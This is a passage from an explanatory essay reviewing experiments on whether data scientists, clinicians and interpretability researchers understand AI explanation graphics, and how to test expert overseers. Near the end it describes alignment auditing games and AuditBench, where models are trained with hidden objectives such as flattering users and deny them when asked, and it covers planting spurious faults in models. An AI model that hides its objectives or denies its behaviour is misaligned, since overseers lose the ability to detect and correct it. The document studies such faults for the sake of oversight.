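These results don't show that anybody understood the graphics better. People's ratings of their own understanding are only loosely related to their scores. In the loan study by Kaufman and colleagues, the correlation was 0.33, so scores accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. In the Explanation Navigator study, comprehension improved a lot but ratings of ease barely changed. Ratings could also rise without any improvement in comprehension.

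AI-written text is especially likely to cause this because it can be fluent and wrong. Suppose a language model looks at the bank's waterfall chart and writes, "Without missed payments, this applicant's risk would have been 0.22." A loan officer may find that sentence clearer than the chart and rate it highly, but it is the over-interpretation that a good test is designed to catch. People new to such graphics gained the most in the experiment, and they are probably also the least able to spot this kind of error.

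The text may still have helped. Readers could learn from a good explanation that a chart is in log-odds or covers only one person. Truss and colleagues mention earlier work in which a chatbot that answers questions about a model improved people's performance on scored tasks. We can't tell from the experiment whether its own texts had the same benefit.

The rise in trust is even harder to interpret, because more trust is only good if the model deserves it. Kaufman and colleagues found that people trusted a biased model less when they understood it better, and that a design change could raise trust in that model without making it fairer. If an AI-written text also raised trust in a bad model, the bank's officers would approve of that model more readily. An average rise across seven scenarios can't rule this out. Better evidence would be that the text raised trust in sound models and lowered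 it in flawed ones.

Truss and colleagues also found that the two ratings were linked, and that perceived understanding statistically accounted for much of the gain in trust. But the same people gave both ratings, so a general feeling that the page was helpful could have raised both. The link therefore doesn't show that people trusted the AI more because they understood it better. The researchers acknowledge that they neither controlled perceived understanding experimentally nor objectively measured what participants believed about the models.

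A few small changes would turn this experiment into a comprehension test. After each graphic, participants could get one question that the graphic answers and one that it doesn't. Some texts could contain a deliberate mistake, and some models could have a serious flaw. If people rated the mistaken texts as highly as the correct ones, the bank would know not to use those ratings as evidence that its loan officers understood the chart.

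## Tests with data scientists, clinicians and other specialists

Most people who took the quizzes on SHAP charts will never need such a chart at work, but data scientists use them to look for faults in a model before a bank or hospital relies on it. Many heatmaps are intended for clinicians and factory inspectors, who know the images well but usually know little about how the software colours them.

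Most of the experiments below date from 2020 to 2024. The models they used are now old, but software still draws much the same SHAP charts and heatmaps, so people's mistakes with them are still informative.

### Faults that data scientists missed

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first asked six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They planted examples of these problems in a dataset of 1994 US census records and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then watched 11 data scientists examine the results.

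For one of the planted faults, the researchers changed the age in 10% of the high earners' records to 38, the average, as happens when someone fills in missing ages carelessly. The models then predicted high incomes unusually often for people aged 38.

Five participants used SHAP charts. The other six used plots of a generalised additive model (GAM), which predicts by adding up the values from one curve per input. The curve for age shows everything the model does with age, so a GAM has none of the hidden combinations of inputs that made the bank's waterfall chart ambiguous.

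| Problem | Participants who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Too many high earners aged exactly 38 | 4 |
| Education appears twice in different forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary bands for working hours | 3 |
| The same type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

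A data scientist could spot the first two problems from general experience. The other four required a closer look at the charts or the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 chances. The test was lenient, since the researchers asked about each affected input and credited any sign of confusion or suspicion.

Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw that being 38 had the strongest positive influence on income, didn't know why, and concluded that it "makes sense".

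### Charts with the wrong labels

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least influential inputs appeared to be the most important.

People who saw the wrong labels were less confident that the model was reasonable, so many of them probably sensed that something was wrong. But they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the other group did, and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Both groups considered the model about equally ready to deploy, and about two-thirds of all participants gave it a high rating for deployment.

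The wrong labels made no difference to scores on the multiple-choice questions. This is unsurprising, because the questions were about what the chart showed, such as which input was third most important, and people can read a wrong label correctly. This kind of quiz can't detect readers who believe whatever a chart shows, but including a few charts with wrong labels can, if readers know the subject well enough to find the labels odd.

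The survey also asked people to describe what each axis represented. One axis of every chart showed a score, such as the SHAP value.

| Chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Only repeated the axis title | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One input | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
| Whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

Everyone had access to a tutorial that explained the charts. People who misread the axis often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. A loan officer who made this mistake might read a bar of +0.25 as a 25% risk of default.

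These figures probably make data scientists look worse than they are. Someone who wrote only "SHAP value" may have known more than that. The researchers also advertised on social media and offered a gift card. They discarded 56 of 253 responses, mainly because the answers were gibberish or identical, and some careless respondents may have remained. But most of the 11 technology company employees whom the researchers watched in person were also confused about the values on the charts.

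Experience helped to some extent. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users did.

### Practitioners who had no charts

Everyone in the 2020 study had charts, so it could not show whether the charts helped. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a group without charts. They asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the same census data. One question was which age range was most likely to have a high income.

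The group without charts had an ordinary programming notebook and hints that included some useful code. Two groups had fixed charts, and two had interactive tools that let them change inputs and compare cases.

| Tool | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 minutes | 59% |
| GAM plots | 3.9 minutes | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 3.3 minutes | 41% |
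| Google's What-If Tool (interactive) | 4.6 minutes | 42% |

The scores with the tools are even worse than they look, because random guessing would score 40%. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct.

The researchers think the charts encouraged people to settle for a "good enough" answer. The times support this explanation more strongly than the wrong answers do. About three-quarters of the tool users' wrong answers were ones the researchers had written to look plausible, but two of the three wrong options were written this way, so guessing would give two-thirds.

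The interactive tools were meant to make people think harder. They took more effort to use than the fixed charts, but accuracy didn't improve. One participant complained about the number of colours, words and toggles.

The group without charts may have done better because its members put in more work. They spent over four times as long on the questions and were far more likely to read documentation and write their own code. The experiment therefore does not show that looking at a chart makes people worse at understanding a model. A fraud analyst with fifty cases a day has no time for that extra work, so without a chart she would realistically just glance at the model's score. The comparison is more relevant to a researcher deciding whether a model is ready for release, since she could investigate for herself but may not bother once she has a chart.

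The two studies also found different relationships between confidence and accuracy. In the 2020 study, people who were more confident in their understanding read the charts more accurately (r = 0.49). In the 2024 study, correct answers tended to go with lower confidence and more scepticism. One possible reason is that the 2020 questions were about what a chart showed, while the 2024 questions were about what was true of the data and the model. Someone who is rightly confident about what a chart shows can still be wrong about what it means for the data and the model, and be just as confident.

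### Trust in numbers that people don't understand

One data scientist in the 2020 study admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values. But SHAP was popular, so the data scientist assumed its makers had a reason for showing the values and accepted the chart.

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) found unwarranted faith in numbers among people with and without an AI background. According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations study finds* (2021), participants in the study's scenario were stuck under a protective dome on another planet, and their food was in a remote depot. They judged robots that presented their decisions in different ways, one of which displayed numbers.

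The two groups had different reasons for trusting the numbers. People without an AI background took them as a sign of intelligence. *Explainable AI* (Lahaye, 2024) quotes one participant who considered the robot intelligent because its output was impossible to understand. People with an AI background thought they could use the numbers to work out what had gone wrong if the robot failed, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant.

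The second reason is more worrying in technically trained overseers, because it sounds like expertise. A tester could check for it by showing them a case where the model failed and asking which numbers show why it failed. Ehsan and colleagues studied how people perceived the robots, so their findings explain why people might trust a graphic but don't show how often they would misread one.

### One difficult view in a new chart

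Data scientists can also struggle with a chart designed for them. In *FINCH*, Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) tested a tool that shows how several inputs work together. The five participants all had a lot of machine-learning experience and knew SHAP well.

FINCH starts with a curve of the model's average predictions, such as predicted bike rentals at each hour of the day. The user then narrows the data, first to weekends and then to winter weekends, and the software draws a new curve each time. Some participants needed help once they had added several inputs, but all learned to read these curves.

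An optional view, which splits the effect of the latest input into two parts, caused more trouble. Suppose the model predicts 100 rentals at 8 a.m. on weekends, and winter lowers rentals by 40 on average across all hours and days. Winter's "main effect" would then bring the 8 a.m. figure down to 60. If the actual curve for winter weekends is at 45, the remaining drop of 15 is the "interaction effect", the amount by which winter's effect at that time exceeds its average. FINCH draws the main effect as a dotted line and highlights the gap between it and the actual curve.

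All five participants struggled with this view, and only three eventually felt that they understood it. The study reports no scores to show whether those three did understand it. Another view showed how widely predictions varied around the average curve, and one participant at first mistook this variation for the model's uncertainty about its prediction. Scientists made a similar mistake, confusing the uncertainty of an average with the variation between individuals.

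The same five people still gave FINCH a usability score of 82 out of 100, which counts as excellent. Five people are too few to estimate how many data scientists would struggle with the interaction view, but if all five do, it needs work. Kleinau and colleagues suggest redesigning it or providing a longer tutorial.

### Heatmaps that helped inspectors

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with people who inspect images for a living. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions (small abnormal areas) in 50 chest X-rays.

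Everyone saw a score from an AI model, and a random half also saw a heatmap of the areas that led to the score. The table includes balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of faulty items that people caught and the percentage of sound items that they passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
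| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy in both experiments without slowing people down. The factory workers found more defects and corrected more of the AI's mistakes. The radiologists did not find more lesions with heatmaps, but they raised fewer false alarms. Judging by the figures, they wrongly reported a lesion in about 23% of the healthy X-rays, compared with 32% without heatmaps.

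The last row of the table is less certain than the others. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five circuit boards and five X-rays. The factory workers' improvement is statistically significant but is only about half a board per worker. The radiologists' decline is about a third of an X-ray each and could be noise.

These experiments measured performance, which can improve even if nobody understands the heatmap. The factory heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could check there for a missing part. When the researchers repeated the factory task with online workers who had no relevant experience, the heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from showing people where to look.

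### Heatmaps from a biased model

A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour reported a less encouraging result in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, according to Healthcare IT News. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

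Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right about 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. About half of them also saw heatmaps.

| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

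With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heatmaps may have helped a little, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would not have made up for the harm from the biased predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour's explanation that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". That may be right, but the trial scored diagnoses, so its results don't show whether clinicians misread the heatmaps or read them correctly and still followed the AI. Asking clinicians which part of the X-ray the model had relied on, and whether that part was medically relevant, would have helped to distinguish the two.

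### Why the results differed

The two studies differed in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Circuit boards | Lung lesions | Respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a visible defect | Find a visible lesion | Judge the cause of an illness |
| AI model | 95.6% balanced accuracy | 82.2% balanced accuracy | Ordinary for some patients, biased for others |
| Help with checking the image | Picture of a faultless board | Zoom | Symptoms and test results |

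A factory worker could check a red patch within seconds by comparing it with the picture of a board with no faults. The clinicians had more information but no quick way to check the patches they saw. A patch over part of a lung may show where the model found signs of pneumonia, but the clinician still has to decide whether pneumonia or heart failure caused those signs.

The radiologists were in between. They could zoom in on a highlighted area, but they had no healthy X-ray of the same patient for comparison. With heatmaps, they agreed with the AI more often when it was right and possibly also when it was wrong, though that difference was small. Only the factory workers became more likely both to accept correct predictions and to reject incorrect ones.

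This pattern suggests that heatmaps help people catch an AI's mistakes when they can easily check the highlighted spot themselves. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the task, the model and the participants all changed together. A better test would give factory workers a biased model and show only half of them the picture of a faultless board.

Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason why explanations added only 1.5 points in an earlier experiment, apparently the Michigan one. Its participants also saw biased explanations, which may have lowered their trust in the AI. This could explain why the heatmaps added so little with the ordinary model. But if clinicians had become wary of the AI in general, the biased model should have done less damage than it did.

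Other medical research also suggests that heatmaps may add little to a prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, then to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, a further gain that was not statistically significant. Because the heatmaps came last, any benefit from practice should have favoured them.

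A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that people did better with AI than without it in 76 of 87 comparisons. Features that explained the AI's output or showed its uncertainty had both positive and negative effects.

Some studies cannot detect the negative effects because participants never see a wrong prediction. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, the AI's advice was always correct, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The experiment on stopping clinical trials had the same limitation.

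The explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right. Truss and colleagues mention research in which people who saw incorrect explanations beside correct AI advice picked up the flawed reasoning and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI. A test that scored only the decisions they made with the AI's help would have missed this.

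## Tests of graphics that show a model's internal features and circuits

SHAP charts and heatmaps relate a model's output to its inputs. Some overseers, especially safety researchers, also use graphics that show what happens inside the model between the two. Few experiments have tested these graphics with people, and most of those measured something other than understanding, such as trust or whether participants could repair a fault. The attribution graph is probably the hardest of these graphics to read.

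### From a prompt to a graph

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe free software that draws an attribution graph of that step:

1. The software swaps parts of the model for a transcoder, a separate network that does roughly the same calculation using features. Only a few of its features are active at any one time.
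2. It runs the prompt and records which features are active at each word.
3. It calculates how strongly each word and each active feature directly raised or lowered every later feature and the output. These effects become the arrows.
4. It removes the nodes and arrows that had the least influence on the output.
5. The user clicks on a node, reads the texts that activate its feature most strongly, and types in a label. Nodes that seem to do the same job can share one label.

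A simplified graph for this prompt might have arrows from "France" to a feature labelled "French cities", then to one labelled "say Paris", and then to the output.

Real graphs are less tidy. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) uses the same prompt to demonstrate a web application for students and other non-specialists. The paper's graph has features labelled "country capitals" in layer 4, "article structures" in layer 21 and "country names" in layer 31. None of the reported labels mentions Paris, so a reader can see that geography was involved but not why the model chose Paris over Lyon.

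One likely reason is that ELIA's transcoder had only 512 features per layer. The smallest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had about 18,000 per layer, so its features could represent more specific ideas.

### What the arrows add up to

The strength of an arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activity multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

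Here are some invented numbers for the arrows into "say Paris":

| Source | Activity | Weight | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 4 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| "French cities" | 3 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| "say another capital" | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error node | | | +0.6 |
| Total | | | 3.5 |

The error node stands for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce from the original model. If the total passes the feature's threshold, it becomes the feature's activity; otherwise the feature stays off.

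This looks a lot like the bank's waterfall chart, and readers can make the same mistake with it. Each arrow shows only a direct effect, but a reader might subtract the first arrow and conclude that without "France", the activity of "say Paris" would drop from 3.5 to 1.5. If "France" also supplied 2.4 of the 3 points of activity in "French cities", removing it would reduce "French cities" to 0.6 and shrink that feature's arrow to 0.24, leaving "say Paris" at 0.54.

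A careful reader could work this out by following both paths, but only if the graph had just a few arrows. The answer would apply only to the simplified model behind the graph. To learn what the original model would do, researchers have to change the feature's activity and run the model again. Ameisen and colleagues found that such experiments generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

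### What labels and gaps can hide

A label may fit a feature's strongest examples and still mislead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features that scored above 0.9 out of 1 on an automated interpretability test but did not respond to new texts written to activate them. For three of the features, the way those texts began may explain the failure. If "French cities" were such a feature, it could stay off while the model processed the name of a French city. An overseer who saw no "French cities" node might wrongly conclude that France had played no part.

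A node can also be missing because the software removed it. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, this step typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. That loss seems reasonable to make the graph readable, but it is riskier for an overseer who is looking for something that shouldn't be there, such as a sign that the model is flattering the user, because the missing 20% could contain it.

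The word "capital" could have only faint arrows, like "National" in the acronym graph, because it mattered mainly by directing the model's attention to "France". Hanna and colleagues say these graphs often miss features that guide attention in this way.

### Eighteen students with near-perfect scores

ELIA tries to make such graphics readable by having an AI model look at each one and explain it in words. Its three pages show a heatmap of the words in the prompt, a comparison of the prompt with known types of task, and the attribution graph.

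Eidt and Feldhus tested the pages with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom were novices or intermediates with language models. The students rated each page and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. Those classed as experts got every question right, while intermediates averaged 98% and novices 95%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus took this as a sign that ELIA had reduced barriers to comprehension across experience levels.

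The results can't support that conclusion. The test had only nine questions, so a score of 95% means that novices missed less than half a question on average. The experts could not have scored any higher than they did, so the test could not have shown a larger gap.

The missing significance doesn't help either, because 18 people are too few to rule out a large effect. A standard approximation (Fisher's) gives a 95% confidence interval of

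$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.30) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{18-3}}\right) \approx -0.19 \text{ to } 0.67$$

Experience might therefore have made no difference or a large one. The approximation is rough here because so many students had the same score. Eidt and Feldhus would have needed nearly 400 students to estimate a correlation near zero to within 0.1.

Nobody used the pages without the AI-written text, so we don't know whether the text helped. The students also often relied on the facilitator for context, and an overseer at work won't have one. Many said the most detailed graphics, such as the main circuit graph, overwhelmed them. People who feel overwhelmed by a graph but score nearly 100% on questions about it probably didn't have to read much of it to answer.

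*AgentGUI* (2026) is a better example of how to run a small test, although it covered records of AI agents' actions rather than a model's internals. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one record in a new interface and a similar number about another record in an ordinary dashboard. The researchers varied which interface came first. Accuracy was 93% with the new interface and 80% with the dashboard. Without one score of 50%, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%. Eight people are too few to settle whether the new interface is better, but the study included a comparison, and the dashboard scores were low enough for an improvement to show.

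### A fact-checker that missed the point

ELIA also checks its own AI-written text by extracting the factual claims and comparing them with the data behind the graphic, sometimes by asking the AI model that wrote the text whether a claim is plausible. Across all three pages, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed.

One AI-written claim that passed was that, for the France prompt, high activity in the late layers suggested "a strong confidence in the model's output". This is over-interpretation, because a model's confidence in "Paris" is the probability it gives to that word, while the activity of the "country names" feature shows only how strongly that feature responded. The feature could respond just as strongly to "The prettiest village in France is", where the model might not give any one word a high probability.

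The checker accepted the claim, reasoning that late layers bring all the information together, which "inherently suggests" confidence. That argument would apply to any prompt, including one where the model was guessing.

In another case, the text said that the word "of" had helped to connect "capital" with "France". The checker confirmed that "of" had a high influence score and passed the whole claim, but the score doesn't show what that influence did. A student who repeated either claim in a quiz would be wrong, even though ELIA had marked both as "verified".

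### A chart of a chatbot's personality

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested a much simpler graphic with 80 people in the United States. Each wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Forty-two of them then saw a circular chart that used the model's internal activity to predict how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, honesty and toxicity.

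To measure empathy, for example, the researchers had the model answer the same questions once with empathetic instructions and once with cold ones. They averaged its internal activity in each case and subtracted one from the other. The result, $\mathbf{b}$, is a direction that runs from cold to empathetic. A participant's instructions produce some activity $\mathbf{a}$, and the score is how far that activity reaches in the direction of $\mathbf{b}$:

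$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

If the direction were (3, 4) and the activity (2, 1), the score would be (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. The researchers then divided each score by the highest score they could produce with instructions written to raise it. If the highest score were 5, the chart would show the score of 2 as 40%.

A reader could easily think this means the chatbot would be empathetic in 40% of its replies. The study didn't test whether people could read the chart, so it can't show how many read it this way.

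The most prominent result from Karny and colleagues is that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. Participants made these predictions before anyone saw a chart, so the result shows that their expectations differed from the model's internal scores, not whether they understood the chart. Part of the difference may come from the scale. On all 15 traits, people who expected more of a trait tended to have higher scores for it. But they rated traits from 0 to 10 without knowing what the researchers' maximum looked like, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings may have made the predictions look too extreme.

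The internal scores are also an imperfect guide to what a chatbot will do. The researchers checked them using instructions written to express a trait at five levels. The level explained up to 90% of the variation in the scores for some traits but only 34% for hallucination (making things up), so a participant who disagreed with the hallucination score might have been right about the chatbot.

People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7, and most wanted to use it again. But they felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour than people who did not see it, and they revised their instructions no more often.

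Participants who saw the chart reported more trust in their chatbots than those who did not, 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = 0.04). Karny and colleagues attribute this to the chart, but the group that saw it had already reported somewhat more trust beforehand (p = 0.19). The change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), so the chart may have had little to do with the difference.

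One participant seems to have used the chart as an overseer should. This person had asked for honesty, saw in the chart that honesty had little weight, and then caught the chatbot presenting false information. The researchers could have measured how common such use is by asking participants to predict, from the chart alone, which of two chatbots would flatter them more, and then comparing the predictions with what the chatbots said.

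### Repairing a fault without finding it

Some tools let users change a feature, which researchers call steering, as well as look at it. In principle, steering gives readers a way to discover that they have misread the graphic, which a static graphic lacks.

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use a tool on an image classifier with two known faults. The tool listed the most influential features, with labels and example images, and gave each one a slider. In the first task, writing on a picture misled the model, causing it to call a banana a zebra, for example. In the second, replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted the model's answer towards a lower-status job.

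| | Writing on the picture | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the model's answer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average attempts needed | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The perfect results in the third row are the least informative. One participant corrected the first fault on the fourth attempt without having recognised it or found the feature behind it. Another succeeded by turning up the features for bananas and cities, which were the right answers. This left the fault in place, so the model could still be misled by writing on the next picture.

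Only one participant understood what the slider did. The slider multiplies a feature's activity by $1 + m$ for one image only, so $m = -1$ switches the feature off and $m = +1$ doubles it. Four participants thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and another thought it was fine-tuning. Someone who believes either of these could also believe they have repaired the model for every image. Several participants saw this danger, and three warned that correcting individual answers doesn't guarantee the correction will generalise.

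The interviews offer some evidence that steering helps people check themselves. Before they could use the sliders, two of the eight participants said they strongly trusted the explanations because these looked plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded. But everyone used the sliders second, so practice may explain some of the change. Both faults were also easy to guess from the pictures, and the researchers caution that people might do much worse with subtler ones.

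Seven of the eight participants valued the tool's example images, but four found its text labels confusing. The sample is small, but the result suggests that anyone testing an attribution graph should check whether readers consult the examples or rely on the labels alone.

Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had tested steering with people. One, with 12 participants, focused on the tool's usability. The other asked 190 people whether they could perceive the emotion steering had added to a text.

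Research on the people who use internal graphics most is also at an early stage. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites interpretability researchers and others to 15- to 30-minute interviews about their experiences and difficulties. The interviews may reveal which graphics confuse them, but won't show how often a researcher misreads a graphic without noticing. None of the studies described here scored interpretability researchers on an attribution graph.

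### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

The most rigorous tests of these graphics involve image models. Software can show what a neuron or group of neurons responds to by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the response is as strong as possible. The resulting images are often strange, with swirling textures and repeated eyes or ears. A simpler option is to show real photographs that the neuron responds to strongly.

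Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared natural images with synthetic feature visualizations. Participants saw examples of one kind or the other, then predicted how the network would respond to new images. The synthetic images helped participants predict correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

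But participants did better with real photographs, and were also faster and more confident. The advantage held for both experts and lay people, though the two groups may not have scored equally well. This is one of the few cases where a tester could have chosen the better graphic for experts by testing lay people.

The networks and the synthetic images have since changed. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, produce much more recognisable images by imitating the patterns of activity that real photographs cause in the network. They compared their images with those from older methods in three tasks with 58 participants:

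- Rate how well an image of a whole category, such as a breed of dog, fits the category's name.
- Rate how well an image for a single neuron resembles photographs that activate it.
- Describe an image of a category in a few words, without knowing the answer.

VITAL did best in all three tasks. The third is the closest to a comprehension test because it has a right answer. The researchers scored each description by its similarity in meaning to the correct name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'.

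However, that task used only images of whole categories, where a right answer is easy to find. For single neurons, where an overseer would need help, participants only judged resemblance. An image can closely resemble photographs of dogs on grass while the neuron responds only to the ears or only to the grass. Görgün and colleagues designed their method to leave out such irrelevant features, but their ratings can't show whether readers draw the right conclusion about the neuron.

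The task from 2020 could reveal when people misunderstand a feature. If they think a neuron responds to dogs when it really responds to grass, they will make wrong predictions about a dog on a beach. The comparison should also include real photographs, since VITAL needs a set of them to make its images and researchers could show readers those photographs instead. Some recent researchers have kept such tasks but replaced the people with AI models. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has one model predict which image activates a feature more, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two models rate feature dashboards.

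### Searching for a planted objective

The closest thing to a test of overseers is an alignment auditing game. The organisers train a model to have a hidden objective or bad habit, and investigators try to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game with teams of people in 2025. As in real oversight, nobody tells the investigators where to look, but the organisers know the right answer.

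Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, have since built 56 models for this purpose. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and denies it when asked directly. The investigator in their experiments was an AI agent, so the results don't show how well people would do. The difficulty depended heavily on the training method. The agent found the behaviour more easily in models trained on documents written to instil it than in models trained on examples of it. A team of people might likewise look skilled or unskilled depending on which models it received.

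Finding a model's hidden behaviour doesn't prove that a team understood the graphics. Suppose a model secretly flatters its users. One investigator sees a node labelled "praise" in an attribution graph and wrongly concludes that the user is praising the model. The team draws no other conclusion from the graph, but a colleague then tries fifty different prompts, notices that the model admires every poem it receives, and gives the right answer.

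An investigator could often succeed without looking at a single graph, because graphics may not be the best tool for investigating a model. The most effective tools for Sheshadri and colleagues' agent used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. A team could also read every graph correctly and still fail because it ran out of time.

Organisers could measure the value of a graphic by giving it to a random half of the teams. But each team produces only one success or failure per model, which is little information. Even if the graphic raised the success rate from 50% to 80%, a study with one model per team would need about 40 teams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

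Asking questions during the game would require fewer resources. Each time an investigator opens a graph, she could write down what she concludes from it and how sure she is, before trying anything else. One game would then yield dozens of answers, and the organisers could see whether the graph, the prompts or a colleague had led the team toward the right answer.

Scoring those answers takes more work than scoring the game. The organisers know that they trained the model to flatter people, but they don't know which internal features produce the flattery or whether the graph for a particular prompt shows them. To mark an investigator's conclusion about the "praise" node as right or wrong, they would have to switch that feature off and see whether the flattery stopped.

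## How a test with expert overseers differs from one with naive readers

A tester could recruit 300 strangers online in an afternoon to read the bank's waterfall chart. They would know little about loans and have no cases waiting. Overseers are harder to test. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they are usually domain experts, who can judge whether an AI's output is accurate, or oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Loan officers, for example, are domain experts, and safety researchers are oversight experts. Both kinds of expert may be able to answer a question about a graphic without looking at it.

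### Experts who can answer without the chart

Suppose a tester asks which input raised an applicant's risk most, and the answer is missed payments. A loan officer could get this right without looking at the chart, because missed payments usually matter most.

The test therefore needs some cases where the chart contradicts what officers expect. In one, missed payments might barely change the predicted risk, while the type of phone the applicant used raises it a lot. The test needs enough of these cases to affect the score. If an officer gets 95% of ordinary cases right but only 40% of surprising ones, and one case in ten is surprising, the officer still scores 89.5% overall.

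The wording of the questions also matters. An officer who sees the phone bar and says "that can't be right" has understood the chart and doubts the model, as an overseer should. But if asked "What matters most for this applicant?", the same officer may answer "missed payments" and lose a mark. It is better to ask which input raised the model's prediction most according to the chart, and separately whether the officer would question the prediction.

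The tester can't predict everything officers know, so some officers should answer the same questions without the chart. If they get 70% right and officers with the chart get 75%, the chart has added only about five points. Such a control group is also useful in tests with naive readers, but it matters more with experts, who have more relevant knowledge to rely on.

### Planting a fault in the model

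A tester can mark a question about what a chart shows by checking the answer against the chart. A question about whether to trust the model is harder to mark, because nobody knows all the faults of an ordinary model. The tester can solve this by deliberately training a model to have a fault.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with several image models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). One model classified children's stage of development from X-rays of their hands. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, so the model could learn to use the tag instead of the bones.

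They then checked that it had learned this. They took X-rays that had no tag and that the model put in some other age group, added the tag, and measured

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{model now predicts "pre-puberty"})$$

If the tag changed the prediction for 180 of 200 X-rays, the score would be 0.90. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.10 for every age group and every planted signal. Without the normal models, a participant could get full marks by distrusting every model.

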